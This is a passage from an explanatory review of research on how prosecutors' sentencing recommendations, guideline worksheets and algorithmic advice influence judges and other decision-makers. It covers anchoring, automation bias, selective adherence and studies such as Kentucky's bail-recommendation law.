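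The recommendation's influence could be weaker when the court convicted the defendant of a different offence, when the circumstances relevant to the sentence changed at trial, or when the defendant had a lawyer. The first two situations suggest that judges don't follow the recommendation blindly. For example, if a prosecutor recommends 18 months for a theft and the defendant then repays the victim, the judge has a good reason to impose a shorter sentence, such as 12 months.

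Cases whose facts changed after the prosecutor recommended a sentence could provide a better test of anchoring than the rest of the sample. For example, a recommendation of 18 months no longer fits once the defendant has repaid the victim. If judges in cases with the same facts imposed longer sentences when the outdated recommendation was higher, that would be stronger evidence of anchoring. Researchers would still have to rule out that prosecutors had recommended longer sentences because of something else in the file.

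The finding about lawyers has several possible explanations. A lawyer may propose a lower sentence to the judge, or point out facts that the prosecutor missed. Lawyers may also be more common in disputed cases, where judges and prosecutors would disagree more often anyway. Sun found real negotiation with the defence only in a minority of cases that had both a defence lawyer and a particular problem with the facts or evidence.

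### Drunk-driving judgments before and after 2018

Lin and Li (2026), in *Bindingness or Determinacy*, studied 32,916 drunk-driving judgments to find out whether prosecutors' recommendations in effect decide the sentence in advance. They considered two possible explanations for such an effect, the legal force of the 2018 rule and the exactness of the recommendation.

Drunk driving suits such a study because it is common and its facts vary less than those of most crimes. The usual penalty is a fine and one to six months of short-term detention. But this narrow range makes agreement more likely. If prosecutors and judges in one city both regard two months as normal for a certain blood alcohol level, they will often choose the same sentence without influencing each other.

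Lin and Li's methods include an event study, which looks for a change around a particular date. For the 2018 rule, the method works as follows:

1. Sort the judgments by how long before or after the rule's introduction the court issued them.
2. Calculate an outcome for each period, such as the share of recommendations that courts adopted.
3. Use the earlier periods to estimate how the outcome would have developed without the rule.
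4. Check whether the later periods depart from that pattern.

Lin and Li found that judges adopted prosecutors' recommended sentences at an extremely high rate both before and after 2018, and conclude that the rule did not cause the high rate. If the rule had forced reluctant judges to follow prosecutors, adoption should have risen after 2018.

This is good evidence that the rule did not create the agreement between judges and prosecutors, but weaker evidence that the rule has no influence, because the adoption rate had almost no room to rise. If courts already adopted 96 of every 100 recommendations, even a perfectly effective rule could add only four. Those few cases might also be the ones in which judges most wanted to depart from the recommendation.

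The pilot also makes 2018 a less clear dividing line, because that year's wording was not new in pilot areas. Sun points out that the pilot's regulations already told courts that they "generally should adopt" recommendations. Comparing courts outside the pilot before and after 2018 would test the rule more cleanly.

### Exact figures, ranges and general recommendations

Lin and Li also compared three kinds of recommendation: exact (such as two months' detention), range (such as one to three months) and general (such as a lenient sentence). The effect on judges differed significantly between general recommendations and ranges, and between ranges and exact figures. More exact recommendations appeared to have a stronger influence.

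One of their methods, one-way analysis of variance, tests whether group averages differ by more than we would expect from the variation within the groups. But a simple comparison of groups can be misleading, because prosecutors may recommend exact sentences in routine cases and ranges in difficult ones, and judges agree with prosecutors more easily in routine cases however the recommendation is worded.

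Lin and Li therefore also used propensity score matching, which tries to compare like cases with like. To compare exact recommendations with ranges, a researcher would:

1. List the facts that could affect both the kind of recommendation and the sentence, such as the blood alcohol level or an accident.
2. Estimate from those facts each case's probability of receiving an exact recommendation. This probability is the propensity score.
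3. Pair each case that received an exact recommendation with a case that received a range but had nearly the same score.
4. Compare the outcomes within the pairs.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Lin and Li also used, suits the last step. It ranks the differences within pairs by size, ignoring their sign, and then compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. Suppose four pairs differ by +10, +20, −5 and +15 days. The positive differences have ranks 2, 4 and 3, for a total of 9, and the negative difference has rank 1. Four pairs are too few to support a conclusion, but the same imbalance across thousands of pairs would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The test is useful for sentencing data because a few unusually long sentences can't dominate the result.

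Matching only removes differences in facts that the researcher can see, and a judgment normally doesn't mention a phone call between the prosecutor and the judge. If the judge has already agreed to two months, the prosecutor can safely recommend exactly two months, whereas a cautious prosecutor without that agreement may prefer a range. Exact recommendations would then match sentences more closely because the judge had approved them in advance. Two cases with the same recorded facts could still differ in whether the judge had done so.

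Results also depend on how a study defines a match. If a prosecutor recommends one to three months and the judge imposes three, the judge has adopted the recommendation, but the sentence is a month above the midpoint of the range. Measuring distance from the midpoint would make ranges look less influential than they are, and counting any sentence within the range as adopted would make them look more influential.

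If exact figures do have more influence than ranges, anchoring is only one possible reason. In the earlier experiments on interval anchors, a range affected people's answers about as much as a single number, but participants could ignore either without consequence. A judge can choose among several sentences within a recommended range without a dispute, while an exact recommendation leaves only one, so the duty to adopt restricts the judge much more when the recommendation is exact. The 2018 rule and the 2019 preference for exact sentences could therefore reinforce each other even if the rule alone changed little.

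Lin and Li suggest that prosecutors and courts may gradually have reached a consensus on the usual sentence for certain crimes, and that the exact recommendation then acts as an anchor. Prosecutors have used that consensus to narrow the judge's discretion. This is plausible, but the consensus could produce much of the agreement between recommendations and sentences without the anchor.

### When prosecutor and judge know the same things

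The laboratory tests that Englich reviews hold the case constant, but in real cases the prosecutor's demand and the sentence both rise with the seriousness of the crime. Kim and Chae (2017) face this problem in *Anchoring Effect of the Prosecutor's Demand on Sentence*, which covers 2,773 sexual crime cases in Korea. They used quantile regression, which estimates the relationship between demand and sentence separately for lighter and heavier sentences, not only for the average one. They conclude that prosecutors' demands anchor judges, and that how much judges rely on them depends on the seriousness of the crime. But prosecutors and judges may also agree more about some crimes than others.

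A simple model shows how large the problem can be. Suppose every case has a usual sentence that both officials know. The prosecutor's recommendation differs from it by some amount, and the judge's own first estimate differs from it by another, unrelated amount. The judge then moves part of the way towards the recommendation. If a researcher plots sentences against recommendations, the slope of the line is:

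slope = w + (1 − w) × V / (V + E)

Here w is the weight of advice, V is the variance of the usual sentence from case to case, and E is the variance of the prosecutor's departures from it. If the usual sentences have a standard deviation of six months and the prosecutor's departures have one of two months, V is 36 and E is 4. If judges ignore the recommendation, w is 0 and the slope is still 0.9. If they move halfway towards it, the slope rises only to 0.95. A slope of 0.9 or more is therefore not enough to show that judges follow prosecutors.

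Controlling for the facts of each case reduces V. If the researcher could hold the usual sentence constant, V would be 0 and the slope would equal w. But if the recorded facts account for only three-quarters of V, V falls to 9, and the slope is 9 / 13, or about 0.69, even when judges ignore the recommendation.

Recorded facts can explain even less of the sentence. Bai (2016), in *基于法官集体经验的量刑预测研究*, tested how predictable sentences were in more than 140,000 cases of causing a serious traffic accident, which contained over 8,000 combinations of legally relevant circumstances. His measure of predictability was 30.5% at first. It rose to 51.1% when he narrowed the discretion attached to each circumstance, and to 73.4% when he also controlled the spread of the sample.

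These figures also give reason to doubt that shared guidelines explain all of the agreement. If sentences for serious traffic accidents are that hard to predict, a prosecutor and a judge working separately should disagree in many cases. A national adoption rate of 97.5% for a wide range of crimes probably also reflects deference, prior consultation or anchoring. But a local prosecutor can predict a familiar judge better than a model can predict judges across the country, so Bai's results don't show how much each contributes.

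Prosecutors can also base their recommendations directly on past sentences. *斡旋受贿精准量刑建议数字化的显示偏好理论面相* describes a model, based on 293 court judgments, that recommends prison terms and fines for a form of bribery in which an official uses another official's position. Such a model partly forecasts what courts do, so we'd expect a good one to match their sentences even if judges never saw its output. If judges do follow its recommendations, their sentences can become data for the next model, which will then seem more accurate.

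### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

To isolate the influence of a recommendation, researchers need some recommendations that are wrong for reasons unrelated to the case. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, found such recommendations in Maryland's circuit courts. Court professionals there record the facts of each case on a worksheet and work out the sentence that the state's advisory guidelines recommend. In some cases, the recommended sentence did not follow from the facts on the worksheet, apparently because someone had made a mistake.

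If a worksheet recommends 18 months when the correct figure for the facts is 24, the six-month error carries no information about the defendant's guilt. Researchers can compare sentences imposed after this error with sentences in cases that have the same facts and a correct worksheet. If judges impose 24 months on average after correct worksheets and 21 after the error, the weight of advice is 0.5. In the model above, the error is a part of the prosecutor's departure that researchers can measure directly.

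Bushway and colleagues found that the recommendation directly affected sentences for drug and violent crimes. For violent crimes, judges seemed eager to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low, but discounted those that were too high. They did not show this asymmetry for property and drug crimes, which are simpler and more common.

Anchoring alone would not obviously predict this difference, since a high number should pull sentences up just as a low one pulls them down. Judges may check a surprisingly harsh recommendation more carefully. They may also want to be lenient in some violent cases and welcome a low figure that supports doing so. That would be selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. A judge who trusts the worksheet without checking it would be making a commission error. The results show that a wrong number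 changed sentences, but not which of these processes was responsible.

The design assumes that the mistakes were unrelated to what judges wanted to do. Bushway and colleagues found lower error rates for more common offences and for staff who had completed more worksheets. This supports the view that the errors were honest, since people make more mistakes with unfamiliar forms. But it also means that cases with errors are not a random sample, so a fair comparison has to allow for the type of offence and the person who filled in the worksheet. Deliberate errors in a defendant's favour would be a more serious problem, because the lower sentence might then reflect an informal agreement.

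The effect on the time defendants actually spent in prison appears to have been small, because parole boards offset much of the guidelines' remaining influence. A drunk driver sentenced to two months of detention in China is unlikely to get a similar correction.

Later evidence suggests that advisory recommendations can also change sentencing across a whole state. Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, found that introducing guidelines can help shorten sentences and reduce both racial disparities and differences between judges. Judges may ignore voluntary guidelines but normally have to justify departing from presumptive ones. The study isolates the influence of a recommended number less well than the Maryland errors do, because guidelines also specify which facts matter and how much.

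Researchers could look for similar mistakes in Chinese recommendations. If prosecutors' software counted confessions twice and recommended 14 months instead of 20, researchers could compare the sentences in those cases with sentences for the same facts after a programmer corrected the fault. They would also need to know whether the prosecutor had discussed the figure with the judge beforehand, since a judge who had agreed to 14 months may have seen the wrong number long before the trial.

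## Automation bias in people who check a machine's advice

Maryland's court records can't show whether judges who followed a wrong recommendation had checked it. In an experiment, researchers can decide when the machine is wrong and make sure people have enough information to notice. The main experiments of this kind tested students, members of the public, civil servants, teachers and medical staff, but no judges, so the results can only suggest what a judge would do.

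### A faulty aid in a flight simulator

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias for NASA in the 1990s, mainly because of worries about pilots and cockpit computers. In 1999 they and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether people watch less carefully when a computer is also monitoring. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*.

Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

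Students with the aid made more omission errors, missing 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also made commission errors, following 65% of the six wrong instructions although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid still improved performance overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 figure comes from subtracting the other results from the total.

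| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the others. If they behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop helping once it went wrong on about one event in five, compared with 12 in 100 here. They would probably become more careful, though. A similar-case tool could likewise reduce a court's total number of mistakes while introducing some that judges working alone would hardly ever make.

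Students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overrating it doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A judge who says that the software is often wrong may therefore still check less than they would without it.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but almost all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards they said the message alone would not justify doing so. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A judge's later account of checking a list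 of cases could be wrong in the same way.

The 1999 experiment shows that people check less when a computer is also monitoring events, but it had no group with a human assistant. A colleague who called out the events might have had the same effect.

### Judging defendants with wrong advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) studied the question in criminal cases. They recruited 150 people in Spain through an online platform. Only 12 reported any work or study related to justice. Each participant read three cases, one each of homicide, threats and trespassing. In each case, seven witness statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

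One group saw the system's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the system's rating. Both groups could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt. The table shows the results for the third case, where the system's advice was wrong. The last row is derived from the two above it.

| Third case | Advice first | Own judgment first |
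|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the advice | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the wrong advice | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Chose "medium" | 46.1% | 43.2% |

Seeing the wrong advice first lowered the accuracy of participants' own judgments by almost 30 percentage points, but judging first gave little lasting protection. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the advice and only 32 afterwards. The remaining difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.256).

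Few people accepted the wrong advice outright. Most of those who were wrong had moved to "medium", apparently as a compromise between the witnesses' statements and the machine's advice. This is less than full automation bias, and it may even be reasonable. A person who has read seven statements pointing to guilt, and then learns that a system which seemed sound in two earlier cases rates guilt as unlikely, has some reason to feel less sure. Counting only the decisions that matched the advice would miss most of its influence.

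The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries and used nine cases with clearer evidence. Participants gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. The advice was wrong in three cases. When the statements pointed to innocence, participants who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and those who had already seen the wrong advice put it at 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong advice moved judgments by about ten points, but the averages stayed on the same side of 50.

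Order again made no difference once participants had seen the advice. Of those who saw the advice first, 29.5% were right in all three cases where it was wrong, compared with 31.3% of those who made their own judgment first. About a fifth to a quarter of each group accepted wrong advice at least once.

Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct advice is less beneficial than it may seem, because it made no significant difference to participants' own judgments in the second experiment. The design probably explains much of this, since the researchers had removed the ambiguous statements and correct advice only confirmed what participants already knew. In the first experiment, which included some ambiguous statements, 63% of those who saw the advice first were right in both of the cases with correct advice, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it. Judges are more likely to want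 help in unclear cases than in obvious ones, so the second experiment is weak evidence about the benefits of a good tool.

### The same advice from a person or a machine

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, which contradicted other evidence they had about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In two studies, the researchers found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more.

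The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, occurred with both sources of advice and did not differ significantly between them. Agudo and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Green and Chen, in which people agreed with an algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

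When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated their design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more alert. This is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence among working officials is weaker than it might seem from the second study.

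Another experiment did find an effect of the label, though only in one direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, already marked correct or incorrect. They also saw a recommended grade of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the recommendation was too harsh. The others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the recommendation was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grades.

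When the recommendation was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average 1.39 points away from the deserved grade if the recommendation was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 points away if it was labeled as an AI's. The difference is 0.20 points, or 14% of the 1.39-point gap. After statistical adjustment, it was 0.30 points, or 22% (p < 0.01). When the recommendation was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

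Labelling the recommendation as an AI's accounts for only a small part of the error. Teachers who accepted the harsh grade would have been three points off. If all their errors went in that direction, they moved about 46% of the way to the wrong grade when it came from a colleague and 53% when it came from an AI. No group graded without a recommendation, so some of the error may have had other causes, such as teachers' own views on what four correct answers were worth.

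Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because teachers rated the source after grading and may have been justifying the grade they had just given. On average, they also rated the AI less favourably than the colleague in both situations.

The Maryland results for violent crimes suggest that judges, unlike these teachers, are more likely to correct software errors that are too harsh than ones that are too lenient. Judges there followed mistakenly low recommendations and discounted high ones. Perhaps teachers see a strict mark as careful while judges see a long sentence as dangerous, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the contrast.

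### How the patterns would appear in court records

Automation bias and selective adherence can produce the same overall rate of agreement with a tool. Suppose a sentencing tool is wrong by six months in 400 cases. Half of the defendants are local residents and half are migrant workers, and for each group the suggested sentence is too long in 100 cases and too short in the other 100. Judges who override the tool give the correct sentence. The table shows how many wrong suggestions judges might follow if they checked too little, and how many they might follow if they mainly accepted suggestions that fitted a prejudice against migrants.

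| Error in the suggested sentence | Followed with automation bias | Followed with selective adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Too long, migrant | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Too short, migrant | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Too long, resident | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Too short, resident | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Judges follow 280 of the 400 wrong suggestions in both columns. With automation bias, the errors cancel out within each group. With selective adherence, migrants' sentences are on average 1.2 months too long and residents' are 1.2 months too short, although the tool treats both groups alike. Neither an audit of the software nor a report on the adoption rate would reveal this discrimination.

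Automation bias reduces disagreement between judges by pulling strict and lenient judges towards the same figure. If judges instead follow only the suggestions that suit them, strict judges keep imposing longer sentences than lenient judges do, and both can now cite the software for support. To distinguish the two patterns, researchers could compare each judge's sentences before and after a court introduced the tool, and look at which suggestions the judge overrode.

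Researchers using court data need to know which of the program's suggestions were wrong. A judge may override more of the suggestions for one group because the program misses a fact that matters more often in that group's cases, and the judge would then be right to override them. Researchers also can't tell from court data whether advice affects judges differently because it comes from a machine, unless some judges received the same figures from a person.

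### Two measures in one pathology experiment

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias and anchoring separately in an experiment with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with the same images and a real AI system's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images.

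The researchers measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for a genetic test. They counted the cases in which a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the participant switched to the wrong side after seeing an AI figure there. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

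The 560 include images on which this kind of error was impossible because the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. The chance that wrong advice overturns a correct answer must therefore be higher than 7%.

In another 29 assessments, correct advice moved a participant from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct one. By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But it also reduced the average error of the estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because many estimates can improve slightly without crossing the threshold, while a few bad shifts cross it. Sentencing has similar thresholds. In China, courts can normally suspend only sentences of up to three years, so a change from 35 to 37 months can matter more than one from 50 to 58.

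To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how well participants' first estimates and the AI's figure predicted their second estimates. The first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. They interpret this as moderate anchoring, with participants giving the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimates.

That interpretation probably overstates the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without the AI. The AI and the participant are both estimating the same true percentage, so the AI's figure would help to predict the participant's second estimate even if the participant never saw it. Suppose that the true percentages have a standard deviation of 20 points across images, and that the AI's figure and both of a participant's unaided estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. In predicting the second estimate,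 the first estimate and the unseen AI figure would then each have a weight of 400 / (2 × 400 + 15²), or 0.39. Experts tend to repeat their own errors, which would lower the AI figure's weight, but the true effect could still be well below 0.44. Some of the 38 overturned answers may also come from people who changed their minds for no particular reason.

Other recent experiments found that people give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped.

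Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants in an online fact-checking task also underweighted the AI's advice, mainly because they were too confident in their own information. Yet they put in less effort when the AI was confident. A judge might likewise move too little towards good advice and still read the file less closely because of it, so a modest weight of advice in the records wouldn't show that the judge had read the file carefully.

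### What raises and lowers reliance

Time pressure probably increases reliance, but the evidence is mixed. In the pathology experiment, a measure of movement towards the AI's figure rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when participants had only ten seconds (p = 0.017). Automation bias occurred in 19 cases both with and without the time limit. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, but 19 cases are too few to rely on. Part of the increase in reliance could also be due to hurried participants making less accurate first estimates. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

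The evidence that a heavy workload contributes is somewhat better. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did in the flight simulator. This happens to both beginners and experts, and simple practice does not prevent it. A judge who has to run a hearing, manage a full caseload and check a list of cases is in a similar position.

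Experience seems to reduce reliance without removing it. On a scale from 0 to 1, pathology staff relied on the AI about 0.06 less for each step up in experience, or roughly 0.18 less with over 15 years than with under five, though only two participants had under five years. Among the Greek teachers, those who were younger and more confident with technology deferred most to the AI. This fits the pattern but could also reflect their attitude to technology.

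Confidence can go with more or less reliance on a machine's advice, depending on when researchers measure it. Pathology staff who felt sure of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, although this result was borderline (p = 0.050). Those who felt sure while using the AI relied on it more, but this doesn't prove that confidence caused reliance, because agreeing with the AI may have made them feel sure. The finding suggests that a judge's confidence after using a tool is a poor sign that the judge checked its advice independently.

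Evidence conflicts on whether accountability reduces automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a finding that social accountability does reduce it. But when Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable in a simulator, performance did not significantly change. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. What people are accountable for also matters. A deviation warning sent to a judge's superiors makes the judge answer for departing from the tool, which could encourage reliance on it, whereas a duty to explain every decision might reduce reliance.

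The two experiments with defendants provide fairly good evidence that people form a more accurate opinion if they do so before seeing wrong advice, but no good evidence that they keep that opinion once they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues do cite other experiments, on predicting defendants' behaviour and on choosing food, in which people who judged first also made better final decisions. The case for requiring judges to decide before they see the display therefore depends partly on whether they keep their first opinion afterwards.

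Skitka also tested warnings and a second person in the flight simulator, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after normal training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, nor did showing "Verify" on the screen or adding a co-pilot. None of these measures reduced omission errors. If judges respond similarly, training could make them more careful about a suggested sentence, but it might not help them notice a problem when no warning appears.

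## How judges use algorithmic risk scores

The best field evidence on how judges respond to software comes from the United States, where many courts use risk assessments. These tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and judges consult them when setting bail or sentencing. Most are simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which over 40 counties use, adds up points for nine risk factors. The tools are only moderately accurate. If we picked one defendant who later missed court or was rearrested and one who did neither, the pretrial tools covered by *Man and machine* would give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

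A risk score estimates what a defendant will do, while past sentences show what other judges did and reflect their views on guilt and punishment. Later events can prove the estimate wrong, at least if the judge releases the defendant. Someone still has to decide how much risk justifies jail. An average past sentence is in the same unit as the judge's own decision, so it works as a suggestion even if nobody calls it one. A label such as "moderate risk" doesn't give a number of months, so anchoring is a less likely explanation for any effect it has.

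### A new recommendation in Kentucky

Courts usually introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one changed the judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used that separation to measure the effect of the recommendation.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge, who decides on bail within a few minutes. If the judge sets money bail, the defendant must post it to leave jail. In 2018, a defendant who could not pay $7,500 spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

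From March 2011, the score came from 12 yes-or-no questions, which *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) reproduces. Scores of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A new charge while another case is pending adds seven points. A past failure to appear in court, a past misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse add two each. A defendant with all four scores 13, which is moderate. A past felony conviction would add one point and make the level high. Judges heard only the level, which was the same for a 6 as for a 13.

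In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail (which Albright calls "lenient bail") for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officials calculated the score. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer on the phone a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. To match the judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to stop recommending lenient bail at a score of 4 instead of 14. It could have used either cut-off with the same predictions, so choosing 14 was a policy decision.

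### Better information or less blame

Albright compares two explanations of why a recommendation might change a judge's decision. Both start from a judge who wants to avoid blame. In her model, the judge grants lenient bail if

chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct < chance of detention × cost of detention

Misconduct means a missed court date or a rearrest. Both sides measure expected harm to the judge, mainly to his or her reputation. The left side is for lenient bail, and the right side is for money bail, which may keep the defendant in jail. Under the model's assumptions, a judge who set money bail suffers no harm if the defendant gets out and offends, because the strict decision then looks right.

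Suppose money bail would keep half of such defendants in jail, and the judge assigns a penalty of 1 to detaining someone and 5 to a visible mistake. The expected penalty from detention is then 0.5, so the judge grants lenient bail when 5 times the chance of misconduct is less than 0.5, which means a chance below 10%.

In the first explanation, a recommendation only changes what the judge believes about the defendant. A judge can infer from a recommendation of lenient bail that the risk is low or moderate. But Kentucky judges could already learn the risk level before the law, so they learned nothing new from the recommendation and their decisions should have stayed the same.

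In the second, the recommendation reduces the judge's penalty for a visible mistake. If the defendant is rearrested, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Albright calls this reputational cover. If this cover reduces the penalty from 5 units to 4, the judge grants lenient bail up to a 12.5% chance of misconduct. A defendant with an 11% chance now gets lenient bail, although the judge's opinion of the defendant has not changed. The model predicts more lenient bail at low and moderate risk, and no change at high risk, where no recommendation applied.

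The second prediction fits the data. Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests. Lenient bail became much more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants as soon as the law took effect, with no similar change for high-risk defendants.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

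Defendants just below and just above the cut-off of 14 are nearly equally risky, but only those below it received a recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above. Some of this gap had other causes, since defendants just above the cut-off were also labelled "high risk" and more of them had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

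This figure may still be too high, because the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. For judges who had previously ignored the level, the prediction itself was new. Albright estimated how often this happened using the border between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If judges react equally to the label whenever they hear it, they had heard it in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9) before the law. Correcting for the other 20% lowers the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or about 30% to 40%.

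| Cases | Starting rate of lenient bail | Increase, in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 | About 50% |
| Near the cut-off, unadjusted | 16% | 6.2 | About 40% |
| Near the cut-off, adjusted | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30% to 40% |
| Misdemeanours with a score of 0 | 66% | 14 to 15 | 22% |

An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), put the effect at 50% for cases near the cut-off, and other writers still quote that figure. In the current version, 50% is the unadjusted effect for all low- and moderate-risk cases.

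The adjusted range understates the uncertainty because it treats the 80% as exact. The data from before the law cover less than three months, so the true share could be quite different. If judges had heard the risk level in only half of cases, the lower bound would be about zero.

The last row of the table provides a check that doesn't depend on the 80%. It covers defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label should have made little difference. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, which is strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

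This result is weaker evidence that judges wanted cover from blame. A judge may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because lenient bail had become the option that needed no explanation. For defendants nearer the cut-off, the recommendation may also have changed judges' beliefs about risk. A "moderate" label means that a defendant is riskier than some others, but doesn't show how likely misconduct is, so a judge could infer from the recommendation that the danger was smaller than the label suggested. The data are inconsistent with recommendations working only by passing on a risk level, but they don't distinguish cover from these other possibilities. Albright says only that the results are consistent with a change in the cost of certain decisions.

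### Whether the public gives judges cover

Some officials behave as if recommendations protect them. Albright cites a report that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected in part that the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment.

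In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether Americans blame a judge less for following an algorithm. In their first experiment, about 2,800 participants read about a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge granted probation and the driver then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and had either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison the driver. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge.

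On a scale converted to run from 0 to 100, the judge who followed the algorithm received about nine points more blame than the judge who decided alone, and the judge who rejected its advice received about six points more. Both differences are small, but if recommendations provided cover, the judge who followed the algorithm should have received the least blame. The source of the advice made no significant difference. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less for it. In a second experiment with a new sample, judges with and without an algorithm did not receive significantly different amounts of blame.

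The average combines two opposite reactions, which the second experiment may also help explain. Participants who generally trusted experts blamed the judge more for rejecting the algorithm's advice, while those who distrusted experts blamed the judge less. Some participants also blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm because they thought the judge had given up the duty to decide.

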